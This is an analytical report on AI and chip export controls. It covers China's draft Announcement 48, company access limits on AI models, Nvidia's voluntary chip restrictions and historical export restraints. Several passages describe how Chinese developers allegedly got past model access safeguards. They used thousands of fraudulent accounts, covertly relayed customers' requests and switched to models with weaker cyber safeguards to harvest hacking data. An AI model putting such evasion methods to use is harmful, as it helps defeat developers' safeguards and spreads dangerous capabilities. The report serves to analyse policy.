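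The duty to register changes of control follows from the case of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that under the draft, Beijing could use export controls to stop a similar sale even if the company had moved abroad first.

Early signs suggest that officials are not using registration to block releases. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet of the state broadcaster, reported that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement (cited in etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). State media had good reason to publicise cases that went smoothly. Developers also have a reason to hurry, because anything they publish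 before the final text takes effect will already be public and so outside the controls.

### One model under each set of rules

Heron is an invented closed model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Its developer trained it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and it ranks sixth in the world for programming. A Brazilian bank wants to use it. In this example, the developer is in Seattle for the two American measures and in Shenzhen for Announcement 48.

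| What the developer does | Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | An order like that of June 2026, naming Heron | Announcement 48, as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the bank's queries from servers at home | Not an export | Barred for the bank's foreign staff | Not an export |
| Runs Heron on its own servers in São Paulo | An export, allowed under security standards | No foreign national may use it | An export with an automatic licence |
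| Sends the bank the weights | Needs a licence, normally refused | Barred for the bank's foreign staff | Needs a licence, at officials' discretion |
| Publishes the weights | Outside the rule | Barred in effect, since foreigners could download them | An export with an automatic licence |

Unlike the others, the June order depended on who the user was. Under its terms, as Anthropic describes them, an American working at the bank in São Paulo could have kept using Heron, but a Brazilian student in Seattle could not.

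If the developer had trained Heron with 9 × 10^25 operations, the Diffusion Rule would not have covered it. Announcement 48 would still have covered it because of Heron's ranking for programming. If five better programming models came out before the developer shipped the weights, Heron would drop to eleventh, and the Chinese developer might no longer need a licence.

Neither the Diffusion Rule nor Announcement 48 would stop the bank, or anyone else with an account, from collecting Heron's answers and training another model on them. An order like the one in June would stop at least the foreigners who obeyed it.

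The Chinese draft also gives developers a reason to keep their models on servers in China, because serving foreigners from there needs no licence. But the bank may have legal or commercial reasons to keep its customers' data in Brazil. The developer would then have to put Heron on a server there, which would count as an export. It would need an automatic licence if it owned the server and a discretionary one if the bank did.

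In December 2026 the Seattle developer could do everything in the table without a licence, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or fell under another general prohibition. BIS no longer has an entry for model weights, and no published rule sets out what would prompt another letter. The Shenzhen developer could also send the weights if it registered first.

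## Companies' own limits on who may use their models

American developers mostly decide for themselves which foreign customers to serve. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refuse to serve certain countries, and Anthropic also refuses companies elsewhere because of who owns them. Sanctions law explains some of these refusals, such as those covering Iran and North Korea, but the companies themselves chose to exclude China.

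### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI lists the countries where it sells access to its API and treats all others as unsupported. The list excludes China but includes Afghanistan, which is under a US arms embargo, so an exporter would need a licence to send an H100 there.

Anyone who uses ChatGPT or the API from an unsupported country, or offers them to others there, risks a blocked or suspended account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel, and some see an error after they return. In June 2026 OpenAI also warned that it would block customers whose payment method was from an unsupported country.

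OpenAI had never included China among the countries it supported, but for a long time it enforced this limit loosely. In June 2024 it wrote to developers in China and other unsupported places that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Baidu, offered those developers cheap or free use of their own models.

Google also publishes a list of countries where its Gemini API is available, but it directs people elsewhere to the version of Gemini on its cloud platform. Customers in unlisted countries may therefore still be able to buy the model.

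### Anthropic's ownership rule

A list of supported countries does little to stop a Chinese company with an office in Singapore from using a model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. According to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly.

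Anthropic's rule would exclude a Berlin software firm if a Shanghai group owned 51% of it. At 49%, the firm would fall below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the group controlled it some other way, for example through special voting shares. The rule does not depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank can use Claude at work. The US government's order of June 2026 would have barred that person.

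Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their managers would rather not. It also said that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American ones. The second reason is partly commercial, so the rule looks less like a pure sacrifice. Still, an executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

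Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls Anthropic's policy the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before. Anthropic's policy was new because it restricted customers by ownership. Anthropic has since added identity checks. If it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't.

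### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where a connection appears to come from | Who is using it, or who owns their employer |
| Payment details | The country of the bank or card | Whether the payer is acting for someone else |
| Ownership records | The registered owners of a company | Control that the records leave out |
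| Identity documents | That a particular person opened the account | Whom that person works for |
| Usage monitoring | Unusual volume, or many accounts behaving alike | The purpose of an ordinary-looking request |

Usage monitoring is the only one of these checks that covers what a customer does with the model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that two warning signs are a sudden surge in new accounts and an account that sends thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

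Checking only how many requests each account sends would miss a lot of prohibited use. Anthropic linked more than 400,000 requests over 20 days to more than 1,500 accounts that it says were used on behalf of Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. That is about 13 requests per account per day, fewer than many programmers send. Anthropic therefore tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation before it bans them together.

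Stricter checks also catch more innocent people, such as OpenAI's travellers. A legitimate company testing software can be mistaken for a rival training a model because it can send as many requests. In 2026 Anthropic limited how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, to make its models harder to copy. It warns that some ordinary customers may need to adjust their software as a result.

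### The distillation disclosures

Distillation makes access rules matter for technological advantage, because a barred company that collects enough answers from a model can use them to build some of the model's ability into its own product. The model's developer cannot then switch that product off.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

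By September the numbers were much larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
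| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | none |
| Zhipu (called Z.AI abroad) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high, though that comparison could mislead if Anthropic counted DeepSeek's busiest fortnight. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime, an AI company known for image recognition, but gives no counts for them.

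These figures overstate the amount of training material. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. The material that reached Anthropic this way included passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu.

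Anthropic stresses above all that training another model on Claude's answers transfers ability but not safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can become better at dangerous work in biology or hacking even if few of the collected answers concern those subjects.

### The replies, and what outsiders can check

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's questions, according to Adevărul. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This does not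 rule out Anthropic's accusation, because Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and also trained it on Claude's answers.

A US official told Reuters that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete. Distillation is indeed standard. Developers everywhere distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and no law forbids distillation as such. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusations in a long-running argument over what separates fraud from normal industry practice. Anthropic draws the line at covert, industrial-scale copying without permission. Its own rules prevent Chinese developers from getting permission, but that doesn't excuse using thousands of accounts under false names.

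Only Anthropic has the records behind its counts. It says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", but it hasn't published logs that would let anyone else check the attribution. It also competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter export controls, so it benefits if people believe the accusations.

Anthropic's accusations have some outside support. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). Five of the six were among the seven companies Anthropic named. The agencies left out Xiaomi and SenseTime and added StepFun, another AI developer. They reported "millions" of exchanges, a far vaguer figure than Anthropic's, and may have relied partly on what the American companies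 told them.

The most independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that they show Chinese companies and universities using American models to produce training data, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents are strong evidence that the practice is common, but they can't establish how many exchanges Alibaba collected or whether it used false accounts. The exact counts come only from Anthropic.

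### What tighter checks have changed

Anthropic said in October that unauthorised distillation of Claude had fallen by about 90–99%, according to CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026). If the baseline was the 174 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and Moonshot from May to July, a 99% fall would leave under 2 million over three months, while a 90% fall would leave 17 million, slightly more than the total it had called industrial-scale in February. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so its count would also fall if campaigns became better hidden.

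CafeF reported that Chinese researchers had told the technology site 36Kr they now needed about ten attempts to get data they once got in one. Unnamed people familiar with the companies told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model. One of them said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. If that is right, it undercuts Moonshot's denials and shows how a company can get around one developer's restrictions by switching to another's models.

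Anthropic describes a similar switch by Zhipu, which wanted training data on hacking skills. Zhipu first tried Fable 5 but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker.

### Cloud resellers and open models

A developer also loses some control when it sells through other companies. Businesses can buy Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms hold the customer's account and billing details. Anthropic's ownership rule also covers these customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, but the cloud company is better placed to know who they are.

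A reseller's policy may also differ from the developer's. When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, kept offering them to eligible customers there. Smaller businesses called API aggregators sell many developers' models through one account, which puts another company between the developer and the user. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies said in September that the accused companies had spread their activity over model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which made it harder to detect because each provider saw only its own share.

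Open-weight models weaken the restriction more, because anyone can download one without opening an account. If Anthropic refuses a company in Shenzhen, the company loses only the difference between Claude and the best model it can download, which may be small for many tasks. Adevărul notes that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with open weights, came close to some of the most advanced models in July.

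Distillation can shrink that difference further. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers and then publishes that model's weights passes on part of Claude's ability to everyone, including people in countries where Anthropic refuses to sell. So a country list is most useful when the company's model is well ahead of the open ones, and it stays useful only if that model is strongly protected against copying.

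### Where company rules go further than government orders, and where they fall short

Anthropic's ownership rule took effect immediately and needed no new law. It is much narrower than the June order, and it covers answers sent over the internet, which US export law has mostly not restricted. Developers can also see misuse as it happens and redesign the product in response.

Companies can also offer a model only to customers they know. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it offers only to selected organisations. Vetting every customer in advance seems to work far better than excluding bad ones from a service open to the public, but it means giving up most sales.

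A developer can restrict access only to its own models. Anthropic can ban Moonshot's accounts, but it can't stop Moonshot from getting the same kind of data from Google's models. A government order could bind every American developer and reseller, leaving a barred customer with no supplier in the United States. The government can also punish the company that did the copying with sanctions or by putting it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American chips as well as models.

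So far the US government has mostly made threats. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's plan would scare them. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". By mid-October the government had listed no company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. By then the companies accused of copying American models had lost accounts, but BIS had approved some of them, including Alibaba, to buy American chips.

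## Companies' own limits on chip sales, and whether they can hold without law

Unlike a model developer, which can close a customer's account, a chip seller usually can't take back a chip, so its own limits have to work before the sale or rely on the buyer wanting to buy again. Nvidia, by far the largest seller of AI chips, has set several such limits since 2025, and they differ a good deal in what they commit the company to.

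### Nvidia's measures

In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that US officials suspect of diverting chips, on an internal list of companies Nvidia won't sell to. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Teter did this after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He dated the decision to June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, but other accounts put it in October.

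Nvidia did not disclose the ban. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Megaspeed was already on the list by then, whichever date is correct. Huang testified that he couldn't recall when he learned of the ban. Representative John Moolenaar asked why Nvidia had never taken Megaspeed off the list if Megaspeed had done nothing wrong, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*.

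A private ban also covers only Nvidia's own sales. Many of its chips reach data centres inside servers that other companies build, and Huang traced the smuggled ones to "our customers' customers' customer". Testimony to Congress suggested that Nvidia may not have told customers who could resell to Megaspeed about the ban, so they could have undermined it unknowingly.

The Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*. This was 13 to 17 months after Nvidia's own ban, depending on which date is used for that ban. A government blacklist is public and applies to every seller of American chips, including resellers.

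Nvidia's second measure was to halt sales that BIS had licensed. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 or other Hopper chips to China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Halting Hopper shipments to China cost Nvidia little, since they had made up only about 2% of its revenue and had little room to grow while Beijing refused most deliveries. Nvidia had also asked to sell its better Blackwell chips there, but the administration had not agreed (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

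Kress's statement did not bind Nvidia. The company's sales forecast leaves these products out, but a company may sell more than it forecast. Securities law punishes misleading investors, not changing a plan. Huang had also lobbied for the China sales. *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes him telling Republican senators that restrictions had not slowed China.

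Nvidia announced a wider programme on 30 November, the day before Huang answered questions from three House committees. It will require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for showing auditors which chips a customer has and where they are, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. It will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a team of former officials will assess the security risks of its products. A new board committee on national security and export controls will meet at least quarterly and consult outside experts, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*.

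The tracking requirement is the most substantial part, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that don't comply. Nvidia also hasn't given a start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to neoclouds that don't comply. That would badly hurt a growing neocloud while chips are scarce, but Nvidia would lose the sale. The requirement also doesn't cover American neoclouds or companies that buy chips for their own use.

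Nvidia also promised to apply BIS's remote access rule worldwide. The rule already applies worldwide, so the promise adds something only if a court strikes the rule down and Nvidia follows it anyway.

| Measure | What Nvidia took on | Who can check it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to Megaspeed | To refuse its orders | Nvidia's staff, and Congress once it questioned them | Nvidia's management, unless the government blacklists Megaspeed |
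| Halt to H200 shipments | Nothing beyond the statement | Investors, from quarterly sales figures | The chief executive, while the licences remain valid |
| Tracking tool for foreign neoclouds | To require it, from an unstated date | BIS, when it audits a neocloud | Nvidia, by dropping or waiving it |
| Checks at customers' sites | To keep making them | Nvidia and the customers it visits | Nvidia's management |
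| Compliance post and board committee | To fill the post and hold the meetings | The board | The board |
| Remote access rule | Almost nothing beyond the law | BIS | BIS, Congress or a court |

None of these limits quantity. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on which chips countries of concern could buy and how many.

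### When holding back pays

A profit-seeking company will hold back if doing so costs less than the trouble it avoids:

$$\Delta p \times L + R > \pi$$

Here π is the profit the company gives up, L is the profit it would lose if the government passed a law, Δp is how much its restraint lowers the chance of that law, and R is the reputational damage it avoids.

At the rate of the last quarter before the halt, Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China were worth $9.6 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that BIS's remote access rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Congress were considering a law that would cost Nvidia about as much, the halt would have to lower the chance of that law by 15 to 22 percentage points to pay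 for itself, which is a lot for one company's gesture to achieve. This estimate assumes that both kinds of sale earn the same margin and ignores reputation.

Both costs may be much smaller in practice. Kress said that demand for Nvidia's newest chips was so far ahead of supply that the rule would not reduce its revenue. In a shortage, Nvidia can also replace most of the sales it gives up in China, because the H200 uses the same production lines as its newer chips. But Nvidia can drop its own limit as soon as the shortage ends, whereas a statute would probably still be in force. Voluntary restraint is therefore cheap insurance against a statute during a shortage, but it costs more when buyers are hard to find.

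Lobbying also affects the chance of a law, and a company that can block a bill has no need to limit its own sales to prevent one. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had "lobbied hard" to kill chip limits in the previous year's defence bill and had won (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Warren, one of Nvidia's fiercest critics, is right, Nvidia avoided new restrictions for a year without giving up any sales.

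The timing of Nvidia's measures fits this account. In June 2026 Warren asked the company about smuggling prosecutions and the accuracy of its statements on diversion, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. The broad programme came five months later, when BIS had just issued the remote access rule, Huang was about to testify, and Senator Tom Cotton was promising that Congress would pass chip bills "one way or the other". The scandal over Huang broke in the same weeks, so it is impossible to say how much of the change the threat of law caused.

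Reputation is harder to measure in money. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion on the day the board announced Huang's return, according to Qazinform. Investors evidently did not mind that he was the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, so Nvidia's reputation was at risk mainly in Washington.

Sellers can also free-ride on each other's restraint. A law would bind every seller, so if Nvidia's restraint prevented the law, AMD would benefit without giving up anything. Each seller would therefore prefer that the others hold back.

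### How much one seller can withhold

Suppose a seller supplies a share *s* of a market and leaves it, and rivals replace a fraction *r* of what it used to sell. Buyers then lose

$$\text{cut} = s \times (1 - r)$$

If a seller with 70% of the market stops selling and rivals replace 40% of its sales, buyers' supply falls by 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If buyers were getting a million chips a year, 700,000 came from this seller and 300,000 from its rivals. The rivals have to nearly double their output to add 280,000 chips, and buyers end up with 580,000.

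| Seller's share | Fraction that rivals replace | Cut for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 42% |
| 70% | 80% | 14% |
| 30% | 40% | 18% |

If the seller halves its sales instead of stopping them, the cut also halves, to 21% in the worked example. Rivals also tend to replace a larger fraction of the lost sales over time. Factories already running at capacity can't add much output in the first year, but rivals who expect the seller to stay away have good reason to build new ones.

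The dispute over selling to China is largely about *r*. Huang and his allies argue that limits hand the market to Huawei. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It is more relevant to compare Chinese output with what China would have bought. BIS had approved at most 655,000 Nvidia chips for China by May. To replace 40% of them, Chinese factories would need to make another 262,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS put their 2026 output at about 390,000, so they would have to raise it by two-thirds. They probably couldn't do that in a year, though they might in three or four.

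AMD could fill the gap faster, because it makes its chips in Taiwan and already has licences for China. But it can ship only as many chips as BIS licenses, and BIS's rule caps the total at half of AMD's American sales. Nvidia's voluntary halt would be much easier to undercut without that legal limit.

Buyers may also have stocks to draw on. The halt does not affect chips that have already left the United States, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing will decide whether those reach Chinese data centres.

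### Japan's cars

Voluntary export ceilings are much older than AI chips. Exporters usually adopted them because the importing country wanted less of the product, to protect its own industry. China's companies want more chips, so the politics differ, but sellers face a similar choice about whether to keep to a ceiling.

In 1980 Japan exported about 1.82 million cars to the United States, where recession and expensive petrol had badly hurt domestic car makers. That November the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have injured an industry, declined to recommend protection. Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen then proposed a law limiting Japanese imports to 1.6 million cars a year for three years. On 1 May 1981 Japan announced a limit of 1.68 million for the year that had begun in April, 8% below its 1980 exports and only 5% above the limit in the bill.

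Japan's trade ministry divided the total among the car makers, monitored their shipments and could require export licences if they went over. The limit was voluntary for Japan, but a car maker such as Toyota could not ignore it.

At first the limit on Japanese car exports had little effect, because the recession had already reduced demand. Japanese makers' share of American car sales rose to about 23% in 1982, as sales of American cars fell further. When demand recovered, the limit pushed up prices. The Trade Commission estimated that by 1984 the limit was adding about $1,300 to the price of a Japanese car and about $660 to the price of an American one. The limit for the year from April 1984 was 1.85 million cars, so an extra $1,300 each comes to about $2.4 billion. Japanese makers and their dealers kept that money, whereas a tariff would have sent it to the US Treasury. The restraint was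 therefore less of a sacrifice than it looks, which helps to explain why the makers complied.

The ceiling counted cars, so Japanese makers sent larger and better-equipped ones. The economist Robert Feenstra estimated that improvements in the cars accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in import prices just after the limit began. The makers also moved production to the United States. Honda began building cars in Ohio in 1982, Nissan opened a plant in Tennessee in 1983, and Toyota started production in California with General Motors in 1984. Honda had planned its plant before the limit, so the limit only sped up a move already under way. By 1990 Japanese makers were producing more than a million cars a year there, none of which counted towards the ceiling.

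In March 1985 President Reagan said he would not ask Japan to renew its limit on car exports to the United States. Japan kept a limit but raised it by 24%, to 2.3 million cars a year. The Senate voted 92 to 0 for a resolution urging retaliation, but Japan left the limit at that level until 1992 and abolished it in 1994.

A company that set its own limit on chip sales would also have to choose what to count. If it counted chips, it could keep its promise and still send China more computing power by selling faster ones. BIS avoids this for the H200 by counting TPP. A seller could still make each unit of TPP more useful by adding faster memory, up to BIS's separate limit on memory speed.

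### Steel

The steel industry went through the cycle twice, first without a law behind the ceiling and then with one.

In 1968 the United States imported a record 18 million tons of steel, and Congress was considering quotas. Steelmakers in Japan and in the European Coal and Steel Community wrote to the State Department, and each group promised to ship no more than 5.75 million tons in 1969, with the limit rising 5% in each later year. Total imports fell to 14 million tons in 1969 and 13.4 million in 1970.

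In 1971 American buyers stocked up on steel in case steelworkers went on strike, and imports jumped to 18.3 million tons, more than before the promises. Both groups exceeded their limits, which had grown to 6.34 million tons each, and no one could penalise them because the letters were not enforceable. Producers had also shifted towards stainless and other alloy steels, which are worth far more per ton, so the limits restrained the value of imports less than their weight. When the producers renewed their promises in 1972, they added separate limits for those steels.

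The Reagan administration negotiated a new set of limits from 1984, and this time Congress passed the Steel Import Stabilization Act to back them. Customs officers could turn away steel from a country that had agreed to a limit if it arrived without an export certificate. Imports fell from about 26% of the American market in 1984 to about 18% in 1989. A falling dollar made foreign steel more expensive after 1985, which explains part of the drop. Countries without an agreement, such as Canada, could still ship freely.

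### When rivals agree on a ceiling

The replacement problem would shrink if the main sellers held back together. In the example above, suppose a rival with a 20% share leaves the market along with the seller that has 70%. If the remaining suppliers can replace a tenth of what the two sold, buyers lose 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of their original supply. But competitors who agree to limit their sales are forming a cartel, whatever their reasons.

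In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to limit sales, but a company acting alone can generally choose its customers. A 1982 law keeps many export disputes out of American courts unless the conduct harms competition in the United States or an American exporter. If Nvidia and AMD agreed to stay out of China, the injured buyers would mostly be Chinese, and Americans might get chips sooner, so a case could well fail. An American server maker that exports to China would have a better claim.

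The companies would run a greater risk in China. Its Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, bars rivals from agreeing to limit sales, and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales. A company acting alone also runs some risk. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 China's market regulator said its preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the Anti-Monopoly Law in connection with that deal. Nvidia can point to American law when a US control forbids a sale, but not when it chooses not to make a sale that BIS has licensed.

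The first steel restraints led to the main American case on voluntary ceilings, *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued State Department officials and steel producers. It argued that the producers had broken the Sherman Act and that the department could not arrange import limits without following the procedures Congress had set. It later dropped the antitrust claim, but the trial judge still said that the president could not exempt the producers from the antitrust laws.

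In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set that statement aside because the antitrust claim was no longer in the case. Two of the three judges sided with the State Department on the other question, reasoning that it had not regulated trade, because no one could enforce the letters. The dissenting judge thought Congress had left no room for such arrangements. Congress then gave the steel producers temporary immunity from antitrust claims, which suggests the risk had been real.

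The decision makes a firm voluntary ceiling difficult. The court allowed the arrangement because the producers were free to break their promises, as they had in 1971. A government that wants an enforceable ceiling needs authority from Congress. BIS has that authority over chip exports, so it does not need to ask for promises.

Japan's car makers avoided the antitrust problem because their government divided the export total among them. In May 1981 the US Attorney General assured Japan that American courts would probably treat the makers as following their government's orders, not as conspiring. Nvidia and AMD could get similar protection from a BIS rule. They can also lobby Congress together for a limit, because American law protects joint petitions to the government, even from competitors. But they can't safely agree on a limit between themselves while they wait for Congress to act.

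### The World Trade Organization's ban

When governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they agreed to phase out restraints like those on cars and steel. Under Article 11 of its Agreement on Safeguards, members shall not "seek, take or maintain any voluntary export restraints" or encourage companies to adopt equivalent measures. The older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO took over, also bans most export quotas.

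These rules bind governments, so Nvidia would not break them by deciding on its own to stop shipping H200s. A government may break them, however, if it presses companies to hold back. In 1988 a GATT panel examined a case in which the Japanese government had asked its chip makers not to export chips below cost and had monitored their prices, though no law compelled them to comply. The panel still found that Japan had restricted exports, because the companies had strong incentives to go along and the scheme depended on the government's involvement. If the Commerce Department privately suggested a ceiling to Nvidia while considering the company's licence applications, China could argue on the same grounds that the United States had restricted exports.

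The United States would rely on the security exception in GATT Article XXI, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The ban on voluntary restraints does not apply to measures taken under other parts of GATT, so the exception can cover voluntary restraints too. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, ruling in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that panels can review whether an emergency exists.

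That disagreement has had few practical consequences. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, but it does not appear to have led to a ruling. Since late 2019 the WTO has not had enough judges to hear appeals, so a government that loses can block the result by appealing. Trade law gives the United States little reason to prefer a voluntary ceiling to a licence requirement, because both need the same exception and neither is likely to face a binding ruling soon.

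### When a voluntary ceiling holds

The older cases and Nvidia's position suggest what to look for.

| Condition | Japan's cars, 1981–84 | Steel, 1969–71 | Nvidia's H200 halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible law is waiting | Yes, with a number in it | Yes, quota bills | Yes, several bills |
| Holding back costs little | Yes, higher prices made up for lost sales | No, once demand jumped | Yes, while chips are scarce and Beijing refuses most of them |
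| Rivals can't fill the gap | Partly; American makers did not fully replace the cars | No, other countries could ship | Mostly, because BIS also limits AMD |
| Outsiders can see a breach | Yes, import statistics | Yes, import statistics | Only quarterly, and only in dollars |
| Someone else can punish a breach | Yes, Japan's trade ministry | No | No |

A credible threat of a law matters most at the beginning, because it gets the seller to agree to a ceiling, but the threat has to stay credible after that. Japan raised its limit on car exports within weeks of Reagan's decision not to ask for a renewal. Nvidia would have one less reason to stay out of China if Congress rejected the chip bills or passed them in a form that allowed H200 sales.

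The cost of keeping a voluntary limit matters most later on. The steel producers kept their promises for two years, then broke them when American buyers suddenly wanted more steel than the ceiling allowed. Nvidia's halt has not yet faced a test like that. It began when China was taking few H200s and other customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. The test would come if Beijing opened its market while demand elsewhere weakened, because Nvidia would then have chips to spare and Chinese customers ready to buy them.

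As the last row shows, the car limit differed from the others because a ministry could have replaced the Japanese carmakers' informal quotas with licences. A company can create a weaker form of this pressure by writing its limit into contracts or letting an outside auditor publish what it ships. Either would make a breach more embarrassing and possibly expensive. Nvidia has done neither for its sales to China. Its new compliance officer will report to the board but also to Huang, who can restart the shipments.

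## How chips reach buyers who are barred from having them

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A server maker sells to a distributor in Texas or Singapore, the distributor sells to somebody else, and at some later step the chips go to China. Nvidia's new checks are meant to address this problem, but after two or three resales the company may not know who holds its chips.

### Resale, front companies and false statements

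A seller's liability generally depends on what it knew or had good reason to know. A distributor deceived by a customer may have broken no law. Nvidia is even further removed from the offence because it sells most of its AI chips to server makers.

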